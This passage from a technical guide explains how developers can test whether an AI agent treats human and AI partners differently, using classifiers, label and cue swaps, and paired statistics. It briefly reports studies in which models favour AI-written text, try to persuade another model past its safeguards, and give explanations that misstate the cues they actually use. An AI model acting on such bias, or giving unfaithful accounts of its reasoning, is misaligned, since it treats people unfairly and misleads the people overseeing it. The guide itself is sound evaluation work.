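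Length alone predicts partner type with 84% accuracy, so the developers rewrite the messages to make both versions in each pair equally long. Accuracy from length then falls to 50%, and accuracy from the full text falls to 76%, so the wording still reveals partner type. They keep the original messages as a second test set because messages from the agent's real human and AI partners will probably differ in length. They will also compare the classifiers' accuracy with that of a linear probe.

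### Asking the agent

A classifier shows that the information is available, but the agent may be unable to use it. To find out, developers copy an episode up to the agent's decision and ask the copy whether its partner is human or AI. They then discard the copy, so the run that measures cooperation never contains the question. Because GPT-4's answers depended so much on what it was asked to find, half the copies should be asked "Is your partner human?" and half "Is your partner an AI?" Developers have to rely on the probe for agents that output only moves, since those agents can't answer questions.

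The agent's guesses should be compared with those of a judge that always answers "human", because many models call almost everyone human. Schumacher and colleagues gave transcripts of the students' game to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-27B, and asked whether each player was human. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of "human" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of human players that the judge identifies). Always answering "human" scores 0.651, because it identifies every human and nearly half the players were human. They tested each model with and without worked examples, and with one, two or three rounds of chat, for a total of 18 configurations. Only three configurations beat that baseline, and the best, GPT-4o-mini without examples after one round, scored 0.684.

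A model can score below the baseline and still have learned something from the text. A judge with 65% precision and 65% recall would get about the same F1 as one that always answers "human", but it would classify about two-thirds of the players correctly instead of just under half. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for human and AI partners. Two researchers who read the full transcripts identified AI players with about 92% accuracy, so the transcripts did contain useful information.

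Other experiments found a similar bias toward answering "human". In Di Maio and colleagues' group chats, AI judges running on models of 20 billion parameters or fewer called too many participants human. They were 47% accurate, compared with 72% for people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judged spoken dialogues with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for people. Several of them labelled most dialogues as human, although one tended to label them as machine.

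Some newer models are much better at telling human from AI partners. On Hager and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%, compared with 55% for the people who had held the original conversations. But Claude Haiku 4.5, also a recent model, scored below 50%.

Even the best models did poorly when the AI had instructions to play a character, in this case a laid-back 19-year-old who wrote very short messages and never ended a sentence with a full stop.

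| Judge | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| People | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona, but it fell to 59% on Eliza, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that both language models recognised as AI every time. So an agent's ability to identify AI partners depends on which AI systems it meets and what instructions those systems have. Developers should test this ability on the kinds of partner they use in their swaps.

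### Recognising a particular AI

An agent may also recognise which AI it is dealing with. Choi and colleagues use the term "interlocutor awareness" for the ability to infer a partner's identity and characteristics. In their 2025 test, models had to name the model family behind an answer or say that they could not tell. The test covered five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) and used maths, coding, writing, political and moral tasks.

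Many models identified their own family with over 90% accuracy. They did much worse with other families, although they recognised GPT moderately well. Accuracy averaged 33.8% for models released before the judge's training data ended and 14.9% for later ones, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five families.

The high accuracy for a model's own family may partly reflect a tendency to name that family regardless of the answer. If each family supplied equally many answers, a judge that labeled every answer "GPT" would identify all the GPT answers but have an F1 of only 0.33. In one control experiment, the GPT judges had an F1 of 0.34 for their own family and at most 0.02 for any other, close to that pattern. The Claude judges scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, so they did not simply label every answer "Claude".

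Choi and colleagues also tested whether models behave differently when someone tells them who their partner is:

- **Helping another model.** One model explained a maths problem to another, which then had to solve it. When the explainer knew the solver's name, weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10%, while strong solvers barely changed.
- **Pleasing a judge.** Most models wrote answers that a judge preferred more often when they knew which model was judging. DeepSeek did worse when it knew that it would judge itself.
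- **Getting past safeguards.** Knowing the target's name did not clearly help models persuade it to produce prohibited content.

These experiments changed an identity label, so they show that models can adapt to an identity once they know it. They don't show whether the models would have inferred that identity from cues. They also don't show whether the models would treat a human differently from an AI, because no partner was human.

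### Interpreting the guesses

Developers can read the classifier's result and the agent's guesses together.

| Best classifier | Agent's guesses | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | At chance | Look for cues with a stronger classifier. If it finds none, treat a zero gap as uninformative. |
| Above chance | At chance | Continue with the swap and the probe, because the agent may use cues that it does not report. |
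| Above chance | Above chance | Continue. The agent can infer partner type, but may not use it when it decides. |
| At chance | Above chance | Look for a leak or a cue that the classifiers missed. |

An agent that guesses its partner's identity wrong may still respond to cues about it. For example, it might answer "human" every time but share less when a message has dense punctuation. Models can also misdescribe the cues they use. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's explanations listed detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI authorship, but in its actual choices all three counted as signs of a human. Its judgments were still accurate, so developers should not use an agent's explanations to decide which cues to remove, even when the agent judges accurately.

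A correct guess can mislead in the opposite direction, because asking the question may prompt an inference the agent would not otherwise make. In their benchmark prompt, Hager and colleagues told each judge that exactly one of the two witnesses was human and asked it to pay close attention. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) goes further by letting a model question another agent for as long as it needs to decide whether they are the same type of model. Such tests measure what a model can work out when it tries. An agent allocating computing time may never consider whether its partner is human, and ordinary requests contain fewer clues than conversations in which someone is trying to expose an AI.

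The results also go out of date. Length was the strongest clue that an answer came from GPT-4, but it was almost useless for identifying GPT-5's answers. A judge may also recognise a model only after being trained on that model's writing, so an agent that can't identify its AI partners today may be able to after its next update, even if the partners haven't changed. Developers should record the date and the versions of the agent and its partners, and repeat the check whenever the agent or a partner changes.

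## Designing and running a partner swap

An agent that can tell people from AI systems may still treat them alike, and a partner swap can show whether it does. Swaps are easier to run on an AI agent than on a person, because developers can restart the agent from the same point as often as they like, and it won't remember the run with the other partner.

### What each swap holds fixed

| Swap | What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in behaviour means |
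|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap | What the agent is told about its partner | Messages, timing and moves | The agent responds to being told the type |
| Cue swap | Wording, or another channel that hints at the type | The request, the record of moves and the absence of a label | The agent responds to features that differ between the types, whether or not it infers the type |
| Full partner swap | The actual partner | The rules and payoffs | Partner type matters by some route, which may include how the partner plays |

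A label swap is the easiest to get right, because developers may only need to change a word or two. *Social Priors* (2026) uses one in a trust game, where a language model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The researchers gave each model the same record of ten reciprocal exchanges and changed only the description of the other player. Models trained in the "antisocial" condition sent $7.3 to a person with no further description, but only $3.7 to a user of an AI assistant. Models trained in the "prosocial" condition sent about $8.6 to both. Both descriptions refer to people, so this did not test human against AI partners, but it shows that a description can roughly halve what a model sends even when the other player has always reciprocated.

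Many agents never receive a label, so a label swap doesn't match their situation well. A cue swap is closer but harder to carry out, because an edit that makes a message sound human may also make it vaguer, ruder or less informative.

A full partner swap is the most realistic kind of swap and the hardest to interpret. Anwar and Georgalos used one on people, who played a repeated game under the same rules with either an AI or another person. Swapping real partners changes everything that differs between people and AI systems at once, including how they play, so even a tit-for-tat agent would show a gap in cooperation. Developers who allow an agent to respond to its partner's past moves should therefore rely on label and cue swaps that keep the record of those moves fixed, and use full partner swaps to check whether the results hold with real partners.

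Including an AI that imitates a person helps separate the effect of the partner being human or AI from the effect of cues about which it is. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a description game with one of three partners: another person, GPT-5 with its usual prompt, or GPT-5 with instructions to write short descriptions based on analogies. Of the participants paired with a real person, 84% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% for the usual GPT-5 and 59% for the imitator. Comparing the two versions of GPT-5 changes the cues while keeping the partner an AI. The imitator can then be compared with a real person, which changes the partner with a smaller difference in cues.

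### A clean label swap

The best example to follow for a label swap is an experiment on people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 participants into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value as time passed. Each group played ten rounds. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", though all the players were human.

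In groups that contained both labels, players with the AI label earned £0.725 per round and players with the Human label earned £0.879, so the AI label reduced earnings by about 18%. The difference already appeared in the opening offers. When a player with the Human label faced one opponent of each kind, their first offer averaged 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players with the AI label also took part in slightly fewer final agreements (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%).

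Several features of this design are worth copying:

- **Players did not know their own label.** They could not bargain differently because of it, so any effect had to begin with how others responded to them.
- **Nothing contradicted the label.** Players communicated only by moving around a grid of possible divisions, so they had no writing style to give them away.
- **The researchers compared like with like.** They estimated the gap separately for players who faced the same combination of opponents. It was £0.147 against two "Humans", £0.121 against one of each and £0.100 against two "AIs".
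- **They checked that the label had registered.** Participants had to identify their opponents' labels after the last round, and the researchers excluded the 84 who failed. They also asked whether participants had doubted that the "AI" players were really AI systems, and 9.2% said they had.

The researchers reported dropouts only for the sample as a whole. Players who received poor offers may have been more likely to leave, which could have distorted the comparison. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants expected an AI to accept less or thought that it deserved less.

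Developers can run the same checks on an AI agent by copying it, asking the copy what the label was and whether it believed the label, and then discarding the copy.

### Running the swap

1. **Freeze the history.** Choose a decision and save everything the agent observed before it: messages, reply times, moves and payoffs. If the agent has memory, replay all of this from the beginning, because its internal state depends on the whole sequence.
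2. **Change one thing.** In a cue swap, rewrite all of the partner's messages and not just the last one, or the partner will seem to turn into someone else halfway through. Then compare the two versions line by line for accidental differences.
3. **Sample the agent several times on each side.** Ten runs of each version is a reasonable start.
4. **Clear the agent's memory between runs**, so that one version cannot affect the next.
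5. **Record the settings**, including the agent's version and how much randomness its outputs have.

Repeated sampling matters because most agents choose partly at random. Suppose an agent shares 70% of the time, whether its partner is human or AI. If developers run each version once, the two choices will differ in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though partner type has no effect. With a small agent, developers can avoid sampling by reading the probability of each action from its policy. A language model that reasons before it answers may reach a different conclusion each time, so developers have to run it repeatedly.

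### Crossing the label with the cues

If developers attach only truthful labels, the label and the cues in the messages always change together, so a gap in sharing rates could come from either. Developers can separate the two effects by using all four combinations, including human-sounding messages with an AI label and AI-sounding messages with a human label. The sharing rates in this table are invented.

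| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages sound human** | 60% | 64% |
| **Messages sound AI** | 72% | 76% |

Write p(label, cues) for the sharing rate in each cell. The effect of the label is its average effect across the two kinds of message:

½ [p(AI, human) − p(human, human)] + ½ [p(AI, AI) − p(human, AI)] = 4 percentage points.

The effect of the cues is their average effect across the two labels:

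½ [p(human, AI) − p(human, human)] + ½ [p(AI, AI) − p(AI, human)] = 12 percentage points.

If the developers had used only truthful labels, they would have seen the 16-point difference between 60% and 76%, but could not have told how much of it came from each of the two causes.

Developers should examine all four cells as well as the averages. An agent might share 70% of the time when the label and the messages agree and 60% when they clash, perhaps because it suspects deception. The average effects of the label and the messages would then both be zero, even though the agent is using both. Developers should also run each episode with no label, since a label may lead the agent to ignore the wording.

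Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used this two-by-two design to study whether language models favour their own work. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated the sets on a seven-point scale. The elements were already written, so the sets did not reflect the choosing model's prose style. The researchers told each model that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Sets labelled "own" scored about 4.9 and those labelled "other" about 4.5, regardless of which model had chosen them.

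This result is good evidence that the label matters, but weak evidence that the true source doesn't. The sets did carry cues, because a simple classifier was right 51% of the time about which of the ten models had chosen a set, against 10% by chance. But the researchers had deliberately paired sets that the same judge had rated almost equally when it saw no label, which left little room for the true source to affect the scores. This matching suits a study of labels, but developers who want to measure the effect of cues need pairs that weren't selected because the agent already treats both versions the same.

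A label can also have a much larger effect than the text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write another version of each. Judges then chose which version better matched the intended style.

| How often judges chose the AI's version | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
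|---|---|---|---|
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Averaged over the true and reversed labels, the AI models chose the AI's version 47% of the time, close to their rate without labels. The text itself made little difference. The models favored whichever version was labeled as human-written, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people.

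A similar design can separate the effect of a partner's label from the effect of its behaviour. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a computer-controlled player labelled either human or AI. This player always contributed to a common fund, never contributed, or matched the group's previous average. Across the six conditions, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. However, participants saw only the group's total contributions, so they could not tell what the labelled player had done. A label may matter more when an agent deals with one partner at a time.

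### Placebo swaps

Almost any edit to a prompt can change what a language model does. A placebo swap measures this sensitivity by making a similar edit that doesn't change whether the partner is human or AI. For a label swap, developers might change the partner's name from Anna to Maria, or say that the partner is writing from Leeds instead of Bristol. For a cue swap, they can replace one human-sounding message with another that makes the same request in a different person's style. If the agent changes its decision as often after a placebo as after the real swap, the real swap's effect is probably due to a general sensitivity to wording.

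A placebo should change about as much text as the real swap, since a single altered word is a poor comparison for a complete rewrite. It must also leave the partner's apparent type unchanged. Developers can confirm this with the classifier they used to check for cues.

Rewording the labels tests whether an effect depends on the exact phrase. Haverals and Martin's original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so the judges might have been responding to a famous author. The researchers repeated the test with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI", and then with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The bias was similar in size both times, which makes fame an unlikely explanation.

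In the invented example, the developers could run each of the 400 pairs under three conditions, with no labels, with both partners labelled human, and with both labelled AI. Each pair has two messages, so that makes 2,400 versions. One placebo for each original message adds 800, and sampling every version ten times gives 32,000 decisions. An agent that makes one decision per episode can get through these quickly, but the developers may need to use fewer pairs for an agent that reasons at length.

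### Why long interactions diverge

The two versions of an episode match only until the agent makes a different move in one of them. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of sharing in each round, whatever its partner's type. The chance that it makes the same ten moves in both versions is (0.9² + 0.1²)¹⁰, or about 14%. In the other 86% of cases, the partners see different moves and may respond differently, so the agent soon faces different situations in the two versions.

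Later rounds can therefore exaggerate a small bias. If a partner plays grim trigger, for example, a single early refusal ends cooperation for good.

Developers can deal with this in three ways:

- **Score only the first decision.** Neither side has reacted to anything yet, so a difference must come from the label or the cues. But this test misses any bias that develops later.
- **Replay a fixed record up to each decision.** To test the sixth round, give both copies the same five rounds of history, record their next move and stop. Then start again with six rounds of history to test the seventh.
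- **Let the episodes run.** The final gap is the total consequence of partner type, including everyone's reactions to it. The 18% loss in the bargaining experiment is a result of this kind.

In the second method, the fixed record may include moves that the agent would never have made, and a language model may respond oddly to a history that doesn't look like its own. Using records from the agent's real episodes is safer, with half taken from games with humans and half from games with AI systems.

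### Agents that favour their own group

In a minimal-group experiment, psychologists assign people to meaningless groups and ask them to divide rewards between other people. Participants still tend to favour their own group. Wang and colleagues repeated this with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI.

On each trial, an agent chose one column from a table with two rows and 13 columns. The top number in the column went to one recipient and the bottom number to another, while the agent itself received nothing. These are three of the columns from one table:

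| | Column 1 | Column 7 | Column 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| Second recipient | 6 | 12 | 18 |

When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so choosing a low-numbered column favoured that group. The researchers used three families of table. An agent that gave its own side one more point took roughly two points from the outsider in the "double-penalty" family, one in the "equal-penalty" family and half a point in the "half-penalty" family.

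As a baseline, agents also divided points between two members of the same group, and their average choice was close to column 7 in every condition. The next table shows the average column when one recipient came from each group.

| Family of tables | Other group made up of agents | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.95 |

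The agents favoured their own group over other agents in all three families, most strongly where favouritism harmed the outsider least. When the researchers described the other group as human, the favouritism disappeared, although the paper's title, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, might suggest the opposite. In the equal-penalty table, column 4 gives an outsider 9 points and column 7 gives 12, so an outsider did better if the agents believed it was human.

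This comparison changed the make-up of the groups along with the label. In the all-agent condition, the researchers split the 64 agents into two equal groups. In the human condition, all 64 agents formed one group and the humans formed the other. The prompts also told every agent that it was a middle-school student, so the agents may not have thought of themselves as AI systems facing humans. A cleaner version would keep the two groups of 32 and change only the description of the other group. It could add a placebo description, such as students from another class.

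The researchers checked whether row order mattered by swapping the rows of the equal-penalty tables. The agents' choices moved to the other end and the pattern stayed the same. They also found that favouritism towards fellow agents grew over repeated trials, as the agents built up memories of what they had done. This is a good reason to clear an agent's memory between runs.

The favouritism returned when Wang and colleagues altered the agents' stored beliefs to make them doubt that the other group was human. This suggests that the agents' belief about the other group mattered more than the word "human" in the task. The researchers describe these agents as uncertain, but the altered beliefs leaned towards the other group not being human. The researchers did not test agents that had no information about what the other group was.

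They explain the results by saying that the model learned a norm of treating humans fairly in training and follows it only when it believes a human is present. That is plausible, but they inferred the norm from the agents' choices and did not look for it in the model's activations. Another possible explanation is that the description made the task look like a test of fairness.

### Models told that they are playing themselves

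A label can change cooperation in either direction, depending on the agent's other instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so keeping everything was the selfish choice. But if both players contributed everything, each finished the round with 16 points instead of 10.

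The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, which they identified by name. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. They also told each player to prioritise the common good, told it to prioritise its own score, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination. They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions.

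The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told that it was playing itself.

| Model and instructions | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both players told to serve the common good | −2.25 | −0.47 |
| GPT-4o, both players told to be selfish | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to be selfish against a player serving the common good | +3.85 | −0.32 |
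| Qwen3, told to be selfish against a player serving the common good | +4.18 | +0.20 |

The first round provides the best evidence that the label itself had an effect, because the models had not yet seen any moves. With the first wording, every model except Llama 4 changed its first-round contribution by 2 or 3 points, up or down, under its own name. The averages over 20 rounds are harder to interpret because they also reflect how each model reacted to its opponent.

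The second wording shows how easily such effects can shrink or change sign, but the researchers changed several things at once. They rewrote the rules, stopped asking the models to explain their reasoning, and stopped repeating the opponent's identity before every round. The new prompts also differed in more than the label. One described a game "against another AI" and used the phrase "your opponent", while the other described a game "with" the named model and used the word "everyone". A model might have responded to the more competitive language instead of the name.

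Repeating a label can also attract attention to it. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the constant reminders, and in one game it counted them. Developers should state a label once, unless the real system would repeat it.

In a third experiment, four copies of the same model actually played each other. When told to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when its partners were identified by its own name, whereas in the first experiment it had contributed less. The change might be due to the larger group, the new wording or the presence of real copies. None of the three experiments told a model that it was playing a human, so they show that models respond to a partner's stated identity but not that they treat humans and AI systems differently.

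### When quality passes for identity

The best-known cue swap on AI models involves sales descriptions and summaries. For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own version of each. The same models then saw unlabeled pairs of texts, one human and one AI, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

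AI texts might simply be better, so 13 research assistants made the same choices without knowing who wrote each text. The table shows how often each group chose the item with GPT-4's text.

| | Human judges | AI models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

In the human baseline, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so much of the models' 78% preference for them may reflect better writing rather than bias. For products, people preferred the human descriptions while the models overwhelmingly chose the AI's, so writing quality as people judge it cannot explain the models' choices. With texts by GPT-3.5, an older model, people and the models differed by only one point on films (57% and 56%).

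The researchers tried to keep the human and AI texts comparable. For products, they gave the models a list of facts taken from the human description. For papers, they limited the length of the AI abstracts, which would otherwise have been two or three times as long. The film summaries were less well matched because the models received only a title and a year, so plot details had to come from their training. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), also tested leaving out the instruction to make product descriptions attractive to buyers. GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions 87% of the time, compared with 88% with the instruction, so the instruction did not cause the preference.

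Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that without labels, the models may have been responding to style or to real differences in quality, not to who wrote the text. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that they had defined the bias as the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. They accepted that the result could be described as a reaction to "stylistic regularities", but argued that a product is no better because its description has an AI style, and that the harm to people is the same.

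Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what the experiment was for. The cause of the models' preference hardly matters if the question is whether people lose business when AI models make the choices. But the human baseline doesn't settle whether a model favours AI partners because they are AI, since thirteen research assistants can't represent human taste in general, and a model may notice real strengths in a text that they missed.

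A new analysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), counts against one version of the identity explanation, in which models recognise and favour their own writing. If they did, each model should choose its own texts more often than other models choose them. Across 21,828 choices, the advantage for a model's own texts was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it may well be zero. This estimate adjusts for how appealing each model's texts are and how strongly each model favours AI texts in general. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points, but could easily have missed one below about 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question bears on his business.

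All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so they evidently share a preference for AI-written text. Either favouring a certain style or recognising AI writing in general and favouring it could produce this shared preference, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

It does show how much noise such experiments contain. Many models tended to choose whichever text came first, or whichever came second. In a typical run, position alone decided about 40% of the items, which is why Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. But showing both orders pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a real preference. Żatuchin also compared repeated runs of the same test, which usually differed by about one percentage point but in one case by 16.

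The developers in the invented example face the same problem if their human-sounding messages are vaguer than their AI-sounding ones. They can test for this by varying clarity separately from partner type. For each pair, they write clear and vague versions of both messages and check that the classifier still identifies the type of all four. If the agent shares more with clear partners of both types, and shares equally with human and AI partners who are equally clear, the original gap was a response to clarity. If a gap remains between equally clear messages, clarity cannot explain it, although another difference in style might.

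## Analysing swap results and finding false ones

In the invented example, the developers first run each episode once, with no labels. The 400 matched pairs give these counts:

| | Shares with the human-sounding partner | Keeps from the human-sounding partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares with the AI-sounding partner** | 260 | 52 | 312 |
| **Keeps from the AI-sounding partner** | 20 | 68 | 88 |
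| **Total** | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The agent shared with 312 of the 400 AI-sounding partners (78%) and 280 of the 400 human-sounding ones (70%), so the cooperation gap is 8 percentage points. The 328 pairs in which it treated both partners alike add nothing to the gap. It shared with only the AI-sounding partner in 52 pairs and only the human-sounding one in 20, so the gap equals (52 − 20) / 400.

### How precise the gap is

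To find the uncertainty, score each pair +1 if the agent shared only with the AI-sounding partner, −1 if it shared only with the human-sounding one, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, 0.08. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

72/400 − 0.08² = 0.1736.

The standard error is √(0.1736/400), or about 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 3.9 to 12.1 points.

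If the developers had treated the episodes as two separate samples instead of pairs, the standard error would have been 3.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two sets of results come from the same questions. It is more precise because subtracting within pairs removes the variation that comes from some requests being easier to grant than others, whoever makes them.

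A McNemar test uses only the 72 pairs in which the agent's choice changed. If wording made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either partner. A split as uneven as 52 to 20 would then occur less than once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

### Rerun noise

An agent that chooses partly at random will sometimes change its decision even when the episode is the same. To measure this, the developers rerun one episode from each pair unchanged, using the human-sounding version in half the pairs and the AI-sounding version in the other half. The agent changes its decision in 48 of the 400 reruns (12%), compared with 72 of the 400 swaps (18%).

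It is tempting to conclude that wording changed the decision in the remaining 24 pairs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why this is wrong. Let δ be the difference that the swap makes to the agent's probability of sharing in a particular situation. For a choice between two actions,

expected rate of change under the swap = average rerun rate of the two versions + δ².

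The direction of the changes is much more informative than their number. Because δ is squared, a moderate effect barely alters the number. Suppose an agent shares with human-sounding partners 50% of the time and with AI-sounding partners 60% of the time, in every situation. Over 400 pairs, the swap would produce 200 changes on average and reruns would produce 196, which are too close to tell apart. But about 120 of the 200 changes would favour the AI-sounding partner and 80 the human-sounding one. That difference of 40 changes, out of 400 pairs, is the 10-point gap in sharing.

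The developers also have to rerun both versions. Suppose an agent always shares with AI-sounding partners but shares with human-sounding partners only half the time. It will change its choice in 50% of swaps, and also in 50% of reruns with human-sounding partners. Developers who reran only the human-sounding version would find no more changes in swaps than in reruns, even though the agent's sharing rates differ by 50 percentage points.

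In the running example, the excess of 6 percentage points (24 pairs) estimates the average of δ² across situations. If wording raised the chance of sharing by the same 8 points in every situation, the excess would be only 0.08², or 0.64 points (about 3 pairs). The effect of wording therefore probably varies a lot between situations, and may even reverse in some. This evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the 24 extra changes runs from roughly 4 to 44.

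Rerun noise differs widely between agents and between decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave language models 16 invented medical cases and reran each case up to ten times with the same patient description. Their main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. Developers therefore can't assume that a rate measured for one agent applies to another agent, or to a different decision by the same agent.

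Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, can make its answers more consistent. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped disagreeing with themselves, though a model they reached through a company's servers still did so in 2.3% of comparisons. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the agent will really run that way, because the change alters the behaviour under test. An agent that shares 49% of the time with one partner and 51% with another might, at temperature zero, never share with the first and always share with the second. An agent with rates of 60% and 95% might share with both every time, which would hide a 35-point gap.

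Running each episode several times and averaging the results is better. In the running example, the rerun rate is 0.12, so chance in the agent's individual choices accounts for 0.12 of the 0.1736 variance. Ten runs of every episode would cut this part to 0.012 and reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.3. Further runs would add little, because most of the remaining variance comes from real differences between pairs.

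### Probabilities and single choices

Counterfactual fairness requires the agent to be equally likely to share with a human or an AI partner. A single pair of results can't show whether it is. A fair agent that sometimes shares and sometimes keeps will make different choices in some pairs by chance, and an agent with a 60% chance of sharing in one version and a 90% chance in the other can still make the same choice in both.

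Even repeated runs say little about a single pair. If the agent shares about half the time, ten runs of each version estimate the difference in that pair with a standard error of 22 points. The developers can learn more by grouping similar situations. Suppose half of the 400 requests are for a small amount of computing time and half are for a large amount, and the results divide like this:

| Requests | Pairs | Shares only with AI-sounding | Shares only with human-sounding | Gap (95% interval) |
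|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 46 | 2 | +22 points (16 to 28) |
| Large | 200 | 6 | 18 | −6 points (−11 to −1) |

The agent favours AI-sounding partners on low-stakes requests and human-sounding partners on higher-stakes ones. The overall gap of 8 points averages these opposite preferences, so it depends on the mix of requests. If about a fifth of requests were low-stakes, the average gap would be zero, even though the agent would still treat AI-sounding and human-sounding partners differently on every request.

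Comparing swaps with reruns helps catch this kind of cancellation. Positive and negative gaps cancel in an average, but δ² is never negative, so effects in opposite directions both add to the number of changed pairs. The developers should report both the gap and the excess over reruns. They should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 400 pairs will find one that looks striking.

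### Supporting a claim of no dependence

If the developers retrain the agent and want to show that the gap has gone, they need more than a new gap that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With only 20 pairs, the 95% interval would extend about 18 points either side of the estimate, so it would include zero even if the estimated gap were still the original 8 points.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the gap is small. The developers first state the largest gap they will tolerate, then try to show that the true gap is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the tolerance and one to rule out a gap below minus the tolerance. If each test allows a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerated range.

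With a tolerance of 5 points either way, the original agent fails because its 90% interval, 4.6 to 11.4, extends above 5. The interval also starts below 5, so it doesn't show that the gap exceeds the tolerance. The developers can say only that the agent favours AI-sounding partners, by an amount that may or may not be tolerable.

The tolerance should depend on how a gap would affect people. With a 5-point gap, the agent refuses about five more of every 100 requests when they sound human than when they sound like an AI's. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows one way to justify a tolerance. It used 5 points to test whether eight models with similar scores were equivalent, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for tolerances of 3 and 7 points. A tolerance chosen after seeing the data supports a weaker claim.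 *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out but not that the remaining ones are small enough to ignore.

Few published claims of equivalence meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None had a numerical tolerance set in advance.

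The number of pairs needed depends on the tolerance m and on p, the share of pairs in which the agent's choice changes:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p / m².

The 1.645 gives each one-sided test a 5% error rate, and the 1.282 gives an 80% chance that both tests succeed if the true gap is zero. If choices still change in 18% of pairs and the tolerance is 5 points, the developers need 617 pairs, so the existing 400 are too few. A tolerance of 3 points would require 1,713 pairs.

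Singh's version of the formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 and gives 445 pairs for the 5-point tolerance. That is too few if the true gap is zero, because both one-sided tests have to succeed, and 0.842 gives each an 80% chance of success but only about a 60% chance that both succeed. As Singh points out, the developers also need more pairs if the true gap isn't zero. With a true gap of 2 points, the agent is only 3 points inside the tolerance, and they would need about 1,240 pairs.

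Repeating runs is an easier way to gain precision than adding new pairs. If the retrained agent's choices vary as much as the old agent's did, both by chance and between situations, running each episode ten times would cut the number of pairs needed for the 5-point tolerance from 617 to 225. The developers should then apply the test separately to small and large requests, because opposite effects in the two groups can cancel and leave the average within the tolerance.

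### Correlated episodes

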